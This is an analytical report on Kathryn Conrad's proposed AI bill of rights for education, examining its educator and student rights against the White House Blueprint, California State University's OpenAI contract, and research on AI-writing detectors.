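# Kathryn Conrad's "A Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for Education" (2023)

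## What is the Education Blueprint, and why did Conrad write it?

"A Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for Education" is a short essay from July 2023 by Kathryn Conrad, a professor of English at the University of Kansas. It proposes five rights for educators (input on purchasing and implementation, input on policies, professional development, autonomy, and protection of legal rights) and six for students (guidance, consultation, privacy and creative control, appeal, notice, and protection of legal rights). Conrad (2023) presented the list as a supplement to the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" that the White House had issued nine months before. Because the titles are nearly identical, this report calls Conrad's proposal the "Education Blueprint" and the government's the "White House Blueprint."

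Most of the rights concern what Conrad calls "automated and/or generative" systems. Generative systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or other media from a prompt. "Automated" also covers essay-grading software and AI detectors, which estimate whether a program wrote an essay.

Conrad studies technology and culture, usually in Irish modernism around 1900, according to a University of Kansas story that eCampus News reprinted as *Author outlines a ‘Bill of Rights’ for AI in education*. The proposal more plainly reflects two other parts of her past. In *AI is an elephant in the classroom* (2023), an episode of When Experts Attack!, a podcast the university co-produces, she mentioned that she had once worked a little in surveillance studies and that she was already teaching with chatbots in 2015 to get students talking about how people relate to machines.

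The essay went online on 17 July 2023, according to the University of Kansas's list of AI resources. It was planned for the following February's issue of *Critical AI*, but the editors wanted it out while people were still arguing about chatbots in schools. Duke University Press describes the journal as interdisciplinary, rooted in the humanities and based at Rutgers University. NORRAG, an education policy network in Geneva, reprinted the essay on 30 November 2023. The journal version followed in 2024 in issue 2.1, which Rutgers describes as a special issue on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The University of Kansas's news story about the proposal lists five student rights but leaves out consultation, the right to ask about AI without falling under suspicion.

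### Teachers after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 6 December *The Atlantic* had published Stephen Marche's "The College Essay Is Dead", and in January 2023 Kevin Roose argued in *The New York Times* that schools should teach with the chatbot instead of banning it. Conrad cites both articles. She thought commentators were telling teachers both that ChatGPT had ended their main form of assessment and that they should bring it into class.

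Conrad conceded that there was "some truth" in the press's fixation on cheating. Students could produce passable work with little effort and AI detectors were unreliable, so teachers had to rework syllabi, grading rubrics and statements on academic integrity. They did this just after the pandemic, with very little training and often with heavier workloads, while a steady stream of articles portrayed them as technophobes.

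Conrad's larger complaint was that the companies behind the tools had long seen education as a lucrative market but had not consulted teachers or students about the products. In the eCampus News piece, she wrote that "AI answered a question that no one was asking."

### The White House Blueprint and its fate

The document that gave Conrad her framework came out on 4 October 2022, the month before ChatGPT. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, wrote it after a year of public consultation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles:

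- **Safe and effective systems:** protection from systems that are unsafe or do not work.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections:** no discrimination by algorithms, and equitable design and use.
- **Data privacy:** built-in protection from abusive data practices, and a say in how others use your data.
- **Notice and explanation:** knowing that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect you.
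- **Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback:** the option to decline the system where appropriate, and access to a person who can quickly put problems right.

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* addressed education from the start. In the launch statement, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) listed people whom automated systems had already harmed, including a student whom AI video surveillance had wrongly accused of cheating. The full text counts education among the "sensitive domains" that need stricter protection, and rejects continuous surveillance in schools where it is likely to limit students' rights or opportunities. But in October 2022, people were thinking of older kinds of software. When Klein (2022) explained the document to readers of *Education Week*, her examples were programs that track students' progress, flag those at risk of failing, customize lessons and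 grade essays. They did not include chatbots that could write essays.

The five principles were not binding. In its legal disclaimer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called the document a white paper that was not US government policy and created no enforceable legal right. The office also expected that particular sectors would need their own guidance, and gave AI in school building security as an example. EdSurge's *What the White House ‘AI Bill of Rights’ Means for Education* (2022) reported that Jason Kelley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought it was unclear what the Department of Education would do with the document.

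The principles came closest to having federal force in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which built on them, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war*. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Axios' *Trump rolls back Biden AI executive order* (2025) reported, and three days later replaced it with one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House Blueprint disappeared from the White House website the same day as the rescission, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025). The Office of Science and Technology Policy's text is still available in the National Archives' copy of the Biden site, under a banner that labels it historical material "frozen in time".

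The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* judged the document "likely no longer operative", an odd description of a paper that never had legal force. The document did lose the executive branch's endorsement, which was the only weight its principles had at the federal level. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* credits the principles with a profound influence on many state and local laws, which a new president does not undo by removing the document from a website.

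### What Conrad kept and what she added

Conrad came across the White House Blueprint in the spring of 2023, when someone mentioned it on social media. She told When Experts Attack! that she loved the principles but then clicked through to a second page full of caveats. She was further disappointed to learn that Congress had already bought 40 ChatGPT licenses, according to the news report she cites, and that the White House had invited the big technology companies to discuss regulating themselves. She called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees.

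Conrad kept all five principles anyway. The essay quotes the opening sentence of each, and she wrote that they "should be enshrined in law and enforced". The government had suggested this itself, when Nelson and colleagues said at the launch that policymakers could codify the measures. Conrad asked for less for her own eleven rights, which she called "the beginning rather than the end of the conversation" and a foundation for policies and protections. Her explicit demand for legislation therefore applies to the general principles, while a university, a school district or a single instructor could grant much of the education list without new laws. This difference matters more now than it did in 2023 because the federal principles are in an archive.

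The student rights stay fairly close to the White House text. The rights to know about automated grading and to have a human make the final decision apply its fourth and fifth principles to the classroom. The educator rights have much less basis in it. OSTP wrote mostly for people affected by systems that someone else had chosen, and it placed the duties on those who design, develop and deploy such systems. It did want developers to consult "diverse communities, stakeholders, and domain experts". Conrad asked for consultation at the point of purchase as well, and she wanted the individual teacher to decide whether a tool enters a course at all. Teachers therefore hold rights against their institution while also having to respect their students' rights, a situation OSTP did not have to consider.

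Conrad chose the language of rights because of that second relation. She told the university's news service that after much reading and discussion, she decided "it really needed to be a question of rights", including students' rights, because educators have a responsibility to protect their students. She took the title from the White House framework, but said on When Experts Attack!, "I don't love it, because it sounds like we're giving AI rights". The proposal is not about the moral or legal status of machines. She is wary even of the term "generative AI", and in a footnote sides with the linguist Emily Bender, who prefers "synthetic media machines".

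### Principles before adoption

Conrad argues that the companies that made the chatbots ignored what teachers know about teaching and have not dealt with the harms of their products. She lists the use of creative work without consent, the amplification of stereotypes, surveillance, the exploitation of low-paid workers who clean up the data, environmental damage, and the concentration of power in a few corporations. Teachers have had to react to each release and try to limit the damage. If this continues, the vendors' release schedule will determine what happens in classrooms. Conrad therefore argues that educators should first agree on principles, then judge each tool against them before anyone adopts it.

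Conrad offers copyright law as a warning, writing in a note that it developed in reaction to the printing press and that large corporations have since exploited its provisions on fair use. She also thought the principles published by the Russell Group of British universities on 4 July 2023 were too weak. She objected to their vague talk of "appropriate use" and to their assumption that AI was a "transformative opportunity", which takes adoption for granted and so cannot help a teacher decide whether to adopt it.

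The argument rests less on the tools' origins than the essay's emphasis suggests. Nobody designed the web for schools either, and Conrad herself has pointed out that teachers adapted to the internet and to Wikipedia. The point about origins has also dated, because companies now sell AI products made for teachers, such as Khanmigo and MagicSchool, and Anthropic has given its chatbot Claude a "learning mode" that asks questions instead of giving answers. Watkins and Monroe praise that redesign in their introduction to a 2025 issue of *Thresholds in Education*. They also describe OpenAI offering American and Canadian college students two free months of its paid service, with a slogan about getting through finals. That offer treats education as a market, which Conrad complained of.

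Conrad's case rests more on the harms and on the power teachers have over students. If an instructor requires a chatbot, a student who dislikes its privacy terms can't refuse to use it without risking a grade. Conrad noted that the European Union's draft AI Act already put systems that assess students in its highest risk category, alongside those used in law enforcement, though strictly this was the highest category short of an outright ban.

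"The point is not to banish LLMs [large language models]", Conrad wrote. She wanted developers to train systems on ethically obtained data and design them with educators, students and their communities, taking into account access, equity and a course's learning goals. She thinks universities could build these systems because they have computer scientists, philosophers and anthropologists on the same campus. In the essay, she does not describe a working example or say who would pay. On the podcast, she acknowledged that training models from scratch on clean data "may be the pie in the sky part".

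### Critical AI literacy

Critical AI literacy connects the parts of the Education Blueprint, since principles are of little use to a teacher who does not know what the tools do. Conrad, who credits the term to the educator Maha Bali, defines it as understanding how automated and generative systems work, their limits, the opportunities they offer and "the full range of known harms (environmental as well as social)". She and her Kansas colleague Sean Kamperman developed the idea in a series of teacher institutes, which grew out of a one-day summit in June 2023, and in *Building Critical AI Literacy* (Conrad and Kamperman, 2025).

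Conrad and Kamperman contrast their approach with AI literacy as most workshops teach it, as a skill. They cite a Barnard College framework that moves learners from understanding AI to using it, then evaluating it, and finally creating it. Such schemes include critical thinking, but Conrad and Kamperman object that evaluation comes after use has begun, as a step toward using and building more. The word "ethics" is similarly narrowed to when a student may use a chatbot and how to disclose it, leaving out how companies obtained the data or whom they paid to clean it. They think this kind of teaching rests on techno-determinism, the assumption that everyone will adopt the technology and that the only task left is to prepare them.

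In critical AI literacy, a class first asks whom an AI system serves, then decides whether to use it at all. Conrad and Kamperman take the first question from the researcher Kate Crawford, who calls AI a "registry of power". As Kamperman explained in the University of Kansas' *New guide helps educators build critical AI literacy*, most teaching of AI literacy is "upskilling" that assumes people will use the technology, whereas their approach requires studying its limits and ethics before using it.

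At their 2024 institute, for example, one group of teachers used Khanmigo and MagicSchool to build a college grammar lesson on the passive voice. MagicSchool's assistant, Raina, sometimes identified the passive in passages that contained none. The group kept the material and proposed telling students where it came from, so that the lesson could also raise the question of whether a chatbot knows anything. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, so a course that relied on catching them would soon be outdated, but the questions about labor, data and ownership would still apply.

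Some people have told Conrad and Kamperman that so much attention to ethics makes AI look too bad and discourages teachers from exploring its benefits. They concede that most online platforms involve some moral compromise, and that it is uncomfortable to argue against one technology "in a landscape littered with ethically suspect technologies". But they argue that a critical conversation about AI gives teachers a reason to re-examine other technologies, including social media, and the confidence to take part when their schools decide what to buy. By "critical" they mean evaluating carefully, which doesn't have to mean finding fault, though they do see many faults in AI.

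This is a good answer to anyone who asks why AI should be singled out. It is a weaker response to the worry that a week of bad news will put teachers off. The institute's timetable is better evidence against that worry, since participants spent most of their afternoons trying the tools and making lessons, several of which had students use AI. Kamperman also gives the tools modest praise, saying they are good at rubrics and at matching a lesson plan to a state's standards.

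## What would educators be entitled to?

Almost all the duties in Conrad's educator list fall on the teacher's employer, a university or school district. Software companies appear only as parties teachers should be able to question or work with. The list's wording is general, and California State University's contract with OpenAI is a good test of how much it requires. That contract was OpenAI's largest in higher education when the university renewed it in May 2026.

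### Input on purchasing and implementation

Conrad wants educators to have "input" whenever an institution buys or introduces an automated or generative system that affects "the educational mission broadly conceived". This is meant to stop people who do not teach from buying classroom software because of a sales pitch. Before adopting a system, the institution should tell experts in the relevant fields about it and let them question the vendors and consultants who promoted it. If the institution wants courses built around such tools, instructors should be able to work with the developers to ensure the tools suit teaching and do not expose anyone to surveillance or data theft. Students should also have an advisory role on any policy that would make the use of a system mandatory.

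In February 2025, the chancellor of California State University (CSU) announced by email that everyone there would get ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's chatbot for educational institutions. Martha Lincoln and Martha Kenney, who teach at San Francisco State University, a CSU campus, wrote about the surprise for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). According to the AAUP's *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education*, CSU paid $16.9 million for eighteen months, and the only faculty and students who knew in advance were two professors and one student on an unpublicized committee. The student association learned of the deal from the press release, a month after CSU had signed. "We were not consulted when the contract was signed", the association's vice president, Katie Karroum, says in CalMatters' *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026).

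CSU denies shutting anyone out. Its chief information officer, Ed Clark, told CalMatters that CSU based its talks with several companies on recommendations from the committee, which was formed in 2024 and included faculty and students. Another official said OpenAI was the cheapest option. Still, the contract was no-bid, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). The committee is a partial defense, since a few educators did have input. But professors of technology policy and data science at the San Luis Obispo campus told their student newspaper that the news had "blindsided" them, which is hard to reconcile with Conrad's demand that domain experts get to question the vendor first.

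The renewal is a more interesting test because the administration had heard the objections many times by then. Faculty, student and staff representatives had complained to a state Assembly committee in August 2025, where Clark called their concerns "valid". Mills Rodrigo's *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight Over AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,600 CSU faculty, students and alumni, a tiny share of the university, had signed a petition against renewal by March 2026. In CSU's own survey of over 94,000 students and employees, 52% of faculty reported that AI had a negative effect on their teaching, while 64% of all respondents reported a positive effect on their learning experience. CSU then renewed for three years at $13 million a year, or about $1.08 million a month, up from $0.94 million, according to EdSource's *California State University renews controversial system-wide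 contract with OpenAI* (2026).

Some faculty wanted the contract. Local News Matters' *CSU renews OpenAI ChatGPT contract* (2026) cites two Chico State professors, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, who argued that without it some students would have only the limited free version and the university's data would be less secure. The administration therefore had input from both sides when it decided. The original contract probably fails Conrad's test and the renewal arguably passes most of it, but the objectors did not get their way either time.

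Conrad would give educators input on purchases but not a veto, and doesn't say how much opposition must stop a purchase. The University of California agreed in November 2026 to a $1.2 million deal for ChatGPT Edu that faculty called "unwise", according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). If administrators listened to those faculty before overruling them, the faculty had the input Conrad calls for.

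CSU was not obviously an outlier. In December 2024, two months before its announcement, the AAUP invited 5,000 randomly chosen members to take an online survey and received about 500 replies from nearly 200 campuses. The AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* reports that 71% of respondents said administrators overwhelmingly led decisions and initiatives on AI. Members annoyed with their administration may have been more likely to reply, and the committee that ran the survey warns that the results may not represent AAUP members or academic workers in general. Nothing in the report contradicts the 71%, but some of its other figures conflict: the share who said AI had worsened academic freedom is 40% in one passage and 20% in another.

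The AAUP committee goes well beyond Conrad's remedy. It wants faculty, staff and students to elect an oversight committee with access to every stage of procurement and "meaningful levers of enforcement", such as an agreement that the institution will cancel contracts the elected committee finds harmful or unhelpful. That would be close to a veto, though it would apply after the purchase.

### Input on policies

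Policies determine what people may do with a tool once it is on campus, and what happens to a student who misuses it. Conrad lets teachers exercise their right to input on these policies in person or through a "representative in the appropriate body for governance", which at a university would usually be a faculty senate. This is sensible, since CSU's 27,000 faculty members cannot all take part in person. The purchasing right should have included the same phrase. It would have helped to settle the argument over CSU's committee, because faculty can hardly govern through a body that most of them have never heard of.

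Under a heading about input, Conrad writes that educators must have the opportunity to "lead" the development of AI policies, which is a much larger role. She does not explain what should happen when teachers draft a policy and administrators reject it.

Educators often have no policy to give input on. CSU left the rules to its campuses, and most campuses left them to individual professors. Ryan Jenkins, a philosophy professor who chairs the AI task force of the faculty union's San Luis Obispo chapter, told CalMatters that he has no AI statement in his syllabus because neither his department nor the university has given him one to use. In the AAUP survey, 90% of respondents said their institutions had launched AI initiatives, but the committee concluded that these had not led to clear policies. It cited a separate 2024 survey of chief academic officers, in which only 20% of institutions had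 published a policy.

Conrad had heard much the same from teachers shortly before she published her list. At the summit she helped run in Kansas in June 2023, many complained that they had no time set aside to work on policy. In the few places that already had a policy, nobody had consulted them about it.

### Professional development

Conrad asks institutions to support training in critical AI literacy, which covers the harms of these systems as well as their uses. She argues that teachers can't be expected to learn this in their own time, on top of their existing work, and that if their employer doesn't pay for training, the free alternatives may come from companies that want to sell them something. A vendor's tutorial on writing prompts would therefore not satisfy this right.

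Conrad and Kamperman have tried to provide such training. The 2023 summit drew 35 teachers from high schools, community colleges and universities. The teachers redesigned an assignment on Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man* in three versions, one that ignored AI, one that anticipated students would use it, and one that built it in. The organizers quickly realized that an afternoon was too short to rethink even one assignment properly.

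They held a week-long institute in June 2024 for humanities teachers around Kansas City. Of the 33 people who applied, they accepted 27, and 23 attended: 20 teachers, two librarians and an IT specialist. On the first day, groups played students and used chatbots to write parts of an essay on climate change. The chatbots' research often consisted of links to sources that did not exist, though later models do this less. Other sessions covered policy, and two participants began a policy blueprint for a local school district.

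For 2025 the two won a federal grant of $218,732 from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Only four institutions received one that year, according to University of Kansas News' *KU English professors awarded NEH grant for 2025 AI, digital literacy institute* (2024). This time they recruited nationally and promised participants a stipend in the call for applications, the National Humanities Center's *AI and Digital Literacy 2025*. The Department of Government Efficiency's cuts then ended the grant, along with the endowment's other awards, but the University of Kansas reported that the institute still took place on its campus.

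Dividing the grant by the 23 people who attended in 2024 gives a rough cost of $9,500 each, though the grant presumably covered more than the week itself. That is a lot for a school district to spend on one teacher. The evidence on demand is thinner. Thirty-three applications from one metropolitan area show that some teachers will give up a week in June for this, but the applicants were volunteers with an interest in the subject. At CSU, where training was voluntary and online, 16% of faculty had completed it by April 2026, more than a year after the university announced the contract. I would not read that as indifference, because an online course adds to the workload in the way Conrad objected to.

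Participants in the Kansas institute were enthusiastic in their exit surveys, apart from a few who wanted more time to digest the material. The organizers did not measure whether the participants' students learned more or used AI differently afterward. The case for this right therefore rests on what teachers need to know to make decisions, rather than on evidence of classroom results.

### Autonomy

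Conrad writes that teachers should decide "whether and how" to use automated or generative systems in their own courses, as long as they respect their students' rights. Institutions should not pressure teachers to adopt a system or penalize them for declining it, and should give them the resources to evaluate good practice. Teaching critical AI literacy does not require teachers to make students use a chatbot.

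Suppose an instructor who teaches first-year writing on a CSU campus doesn't want ChatGPT Edu in her course. Conrad's clause protects her, and CSU's official position is much the same, since its AI website leaves decisions about generative AI in a course to the faculty. But her students still have the accounts. CSU tutoring centers have had to advise students whose professors accuse them of cheating with the tools the university wants them to learn. She can keep the chatbot out of her assignments, but the university's purchase has made her job harder, and Conrad gives her only input into the decision to buy it.

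A teacher may not be able to avoid AI altogether. Only 15% of respondents to the AAUP survey said they had to use AI, but nearly 81% had to use systems such as Canvas, the software through which many universities run their courses, or Google's office programs. The AAUP committee says these include predictive analytics even when the AI features are supposedly off, so a teacher who declines to use AI but must post her grades in Canvas is still using a system that includes them. The committee concluded that faculty, staff and students lack meaningful ways to opt out, although it doesn't say how many have tried.

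Now suppose the same instructor likes the chatbot and wants to require it for every draft. Conrad's educator rights allow this, but students may ask the instructor why, and they can opt out of an assignment that may expose their creative work to surveillance or unpaid use. She could argue that the risk is small because ChatGPT Edu does not, by default, use what people type to train OpenAI's models. A student might reply that a company can use data in other ways. If the objection holds, the instructor has to let that student complete the assignment without the chatbot.

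So Conrad's list protects a teacher's freedom to refuse a tool much more strongly than the freedom to impose one. This seems right to me because teachers grade their students, but a teacher who believes students need practice with AI could fairly complain that the list favors caution.

Educators' autonomy also creates difficulties for students, who take several courses at once. One San Luis Obispo student told CalMatters that one professor required an AI note-taking app, while an English teacher was sad that students would use AI to write at all. The student association has complained about inconsistent policies across classes. Conrad would answer that every instructor owes students clear guidance, but clear rules could still differ from class to class.

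The phrase "your courses" fits a professor better than a schoolteacher whose district sets the curriculum, or an adjunct who teaches one of thirty sections from a common syllabus. Conrad meant her list for all of them, but she does not address who decides when a course has many teachers. The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) has a more serious version of this problem. It calls for AI to be "a matter of Senate authority" and also for each instructor to choose the technology in the classroom. Those demands would conflict if a senate voted to require or ban a tool.

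### Protection of legal rights

The last educator right is that nobody should make a teacher submit to an automated or generative system that infringes her legal rights, which Conrad says include "those stated above." The student list ends with the same words.

The parenthesis makes the sentence circular if read literally. The rights stated above are input, training and autonomy, and most teachers have no legal right to any of them. The sentence makes them legal rights only by calling them so, then forbids systems that violate them because they are legal rights. Without the parenthesis, the sentence would be sound but would add little, since an employer may not violate a teacher's legal rights with or without software.

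The clause makes most sense as a present-tense description of what would be true if Conrad's proposals became law. "Those stated above" could be read more charitably to also include the five White House principles, which the essay quotes before its own list, but those were not enforceable either.

Some teachers do have a legal right that resembles input. California's labor law for higher education can require a public university to "meet and confer" with a faculty union over changes that affect its members' work. The California Faculty Association demanded such talks about CSU's AI initiative, CSU refused, and the union filed a charge with the state's labor board in April 2025. The board issued a complaint against CSU in January 2026. The two sides failed to settle in March, and a hearing had begun by the summer, according to the California Faculty Association's *CFA’s PERB Hearing on Management’s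 AI Initiative Now Underway*.

This right belongs to the union, not the individual teacher, and it too is a right to talks. In a separate dispute reported in CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026), Sacramento State agreed to meet and confer before introducing bots whose main purpose is to do union members' work or evaluate faculty, but it did not agree to give the union a veto.

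The California Faculty Association has sought more in its contract talks with CSU. It proposed a contract article on AI that would protect both faculty who use the technology and faculty who refuse it, and provide professional development. These provisions are close to Conrad's rights to autonomy and training. The article would make those rights enforceable for the people it covered, so the parenthesis would then be partly true.

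## What would students be entitled to?

The work of honoring Conrad's six student rights would fall mostly on the instructor, who sets the assignments, writes the rules about AI and gives the grades. Guidance and consultation require little more than a better syllabus and some patience. The opt-out, the appeal and the right to a human grader require much more, and most of the problems come from their wording.

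### Guidance

Students may expect "clear guidance" from their instructor on whether and how automated or generative systems are being used in any of their coursework. The instructor also has to name the tools that are appropriate for each assignment, so a line in the syllabus about using AI responsibly would not be enough. An instructor can ban these tools or fully permit them and still satisfy this right, provided students know which policy applies.

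On When Experts Attack!, Conrad explained why she wants tools to be named. "AI" is a very broad term that includes Siri and, at some level, spellcheck. She recommended the grammar checker Grammarly to her students until the company added a text generator, "which ticks me off to no end". A student who has used Grammarly since high school could now break a no-AI rule without installing anything new.

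Conrad also found that students disagree about whether they may use a chatbot when the instructor has no policy. Her text doesn't settle this. If an instructor never writes a rule, as some at California State University have not, students are denied the guidance they would be entitled to and still don't know what they may do. A default would help, such as allowing students to use any tool the syllabus does not forbid.

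### Consultation

Before handing in an assignment, students may ask their instructor and the administration about the use of AI "without fear of reprisal or assumption of wrongdoing". They may ask why an assignment requires a particular system. Conrad adds that instructors should be respectful toward students who have been using AI in other courses or privately.

Conrad had thought it obvious that students could ask, but several told her they were afraid that asking would make them look guilty. She thinks this fear is worst among students with the most to lose, such as those on scholarships and non-native English speakers. Her syllabi now tell students that they may ask and that she will not assume the worst.

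An instructor can adopt this right immediately, but nobody can easily enforce it. If a student asks about Grammarly and her instructor then reads her next essay more suspiciously, neither of them may be able to tell whether the question was the cause. The right also covers only questions asked "prior to submitting", so it doesn't protect a student who realizes after submitting that she may have broken a rule and wants to admit it. Conrad also doesn't quite say that anyone has to answer students' questions.

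### Privacy and creative control

Conrad's 2023 text would let students decline any assignment that could expose their creative work to "data surveillance and use without compensation". It also says institutions must protect students from privacy breaches and exploitation. The 2024 journal version broadens the opt-out. MacArthur (2026) quotes it as also covering assignments "that might put [their] privacy at risk", in *Commercial Generative AI Is a Good Idea for Teaching Writing!*, a chapter that argues against its title.

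The extra phrase matters because much of what students give a chatbot is not creative work. The 2023 wording covers a poem or an essay, but it does not obviously cover what a student types about her own health in a psychology exercise, or the record of when she logs in and what she asks. MacArthur argues that companies harvest these usage patterns even when they ostensibly don't take the writing itself. Under the 2024 wording, a student could object to this harvesting too.

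Even the older wording may go further than Conrad intended. Turnitin sells software that checks essays for plagiarism and now for AI. MacArthur recounts that the company trained its plagiarism checker on huge amounts of student writing without consent or payment, and was sold for $1.75 billion in 2019. A student who must submit her essay through Turnitin therefore seems to have grounds for opting out, even if the assignment has nothing to do with AI.

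Conrad's argument for the opt-out is partly legal. On the podcast, she said that it is not a teacher's role to give away students' data, and that doing so is "legally suspect" because of the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). According to MOREnet's *Case Studies in AI* (2025), this federal law gives parents, or students once they are old enough, access to education records and forbids schools to disclose those records without consent or specific safeguards.

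FERPA provides weaker support than Conrad suggests. It protects the records a school keeps about a student, and a draft the student types into a chatbot may not be such a record. A university can also put safeguards in its contract with the vendor. *Student Privacy's Student Neglect* (Zeide, 2025) argues that student privacy law as a whole does not meaningfully protect students' privacy because it is outdated and centers on parents and institutions.

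Conrad's ethical argument is better. People often tell her that students give away their data all the time, so one more chatbot hardly matters. She replies that a teacher shouldn't assign a student to leave her door open just because her apartment has already been robbed. A student may choose to take risks with her own data, but an assignment takes that choice away. Conrad also calls generative models a "leaky container", a term from surveillance studies, because what people put in sometimes comes out almost unchanged. A contract that forbids the vendor to keep students' writing or train on it would reduce that risk.

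The opt-out applies only when an assignment puts a student's work or data at risk. Objecting to a chatbot's energy use, to the treatment of the workers who clean its data, or to letting a machine draft her sentences would not be enough on its own. If her university ran a model on its own servers and deleted everything afterward, she would have to use it. Conrad seems to have come to see this as a gap. In a comment on Marc Watkins's newsletter two years later, she wrote that she would keep the same principles but perhaps add "a simple right to refusal" for both students and educators.

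Conrad also does not say what happens after a student opts out. The blueprint does not guarantee that the student will get another assignment of equal weight or that their grade will not suffer. Without both guarantees, few students would opt out.

### Appeal

A student may appeal a charge of academic misconduct if she is "falsely accused" of using AI inappropriately. This must mean any student who disputes the charge, since the appeal is supposed to establish whether she is innocent. The accused student is invited to a conversation and given a chance to show her work. Any punishment must rest on "the same standard of evidence as any other academic misconduct charges", and everyone involved should recognize that detectors are "at present fallible and subject to false positives".

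In a note, Conrad cites an instructor who failed his students because ChatGPT told him, wrongly, that it had written their papers. Her main evidence that detectors treat some students worse than others was an April 2023 study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, in which Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, against 5.19% of the eighth graders' essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

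Liang and colleagues traced the gap to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words in a text. Chatbots and people with a limited vocabulary both tend to write predictable prose. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the eighth graders' essays, the average rate rose to 56.65%. When they had it improve the word choice in the TOEFL essays, that rate fell to 11.77%, so students could use AI to make their writing look more human to detectors.

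The samples were small, and thirteen-year-olds' school essays are an odd comparison for an adult language test. Most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a model from 2019. But the difference was very large, and Conrad had good reason to rely on the finding in July 2023.

### Detectors since 2023

The best commercial AI detectors now almost never flag text that a person wrote unaided. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages that well-known writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or about 4%, and 16 of those were fiction.

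The best evidence for a classroom comes from admissions essays, since applicants are more like students than professional writers are. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. They also checked for the bias that Liang and colleagues had reported, and found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

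False accusations are still possible, because a detector that made no errors in 495 passages could have a true error rate of around 0.6%. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution first decide what share of human texts it will accept wrongly flagging, then choose a detector that stays under that cap. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. A large university collects 10,000 essays very quickly, and if all were honestly written, a detector that just met this cap would still flag 50 of them.

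Accuracy also varies from one detector to another. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector, Binoculars, flagged 0.0% of them and another, Log-rank, flagged 100%. These are mostly research tools, but an instructor looking for a free detector may well find a similar one. According to Chicago Booth, the commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested were less accurate on passages under 50 words, and a post on a class discussion board is about that long.

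The harder problem now is text that a student wrote and a chatbot edited. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 abstracts of published papers and had a language model polish the prose. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 64% and 38% of the polished versions. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, those figures rose to 80% and 49%. The researchers then ran all the AI-written and AI-edited versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, and the two detectors caught fewer than 4% of them.

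The prompt asked for more than grammar correction, so some instructors would count this editing as misuse. Even so, a student who openly uses a chatbot to polish her own essay is much more likely to be flagged than one who has a chatbot write it and then pays to disguise the text. Conrad's claim that detectors are fallible is still true. The best tools now rarely produce the false positives she had in mind, but they can't determine whether a student did anything wrong.

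### A flagged student

Suppose a first-year student writes in her second language, and her syllabus forbids AI-generated text but does not mention editing. She drafts an essay herself, has a chatbot improve the wording and hands it in. Her instructor pastes the essay into a detector, which scores it as 98% AI.

It isn't clear what the number means. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, lists several things such a score could mean: the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. None of these is the probability that she broke a rule.

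Under Conrad's list, she can first point out that her instructor owed her guidance on specific tools and gave her none. The instructor must then invite her to a conversation and let her show her work. For most students that means drafts and the file's version history, and here it would include the chat log. The university can punish her only on the kind of evidence it would need in a case of plagiarism or a stolen exam. Karr and colleagues similarly recommend reviewing drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation.

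She may still lose, because her log would prove that she wrote the draft and that a chatbot rewrote it, and a panel could decide that rewritten text counts as AI-generated. Conrad's process would at least establish what she did, which the score could not.

Conrad leaves much for the university to decide. She does not say who hears the appeal, and if it goes back to the instructor who made the charge, the student gets no independent review. The "same standard" protects a student only as well as the existing standard does. Some universities require only that misconduct be more likely than not, while others require clear and convincing evidence. Where an instructor can fail a student for plagiarism on her own judgment, she can do the same in an AI case. Conrad also does not say who has to prove what. A student who wrote her essay in one sitting, in a program that saves no history, would have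 no record of her work to present, even though she is allowed to present one.

The most important omission is a rule on whether a detector's score may count at all. A panel that is told detectors are fallible may treat the score with care, but it can still use it. The comparison with plagiarism favors the student, because a plagiarism report points to the copied source, which she and the panel can read. AI detectors cannot cite evidence of that kind, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) observes, so she has nothing to check or rebut. On that reading, a score alone never meets the usual standard.

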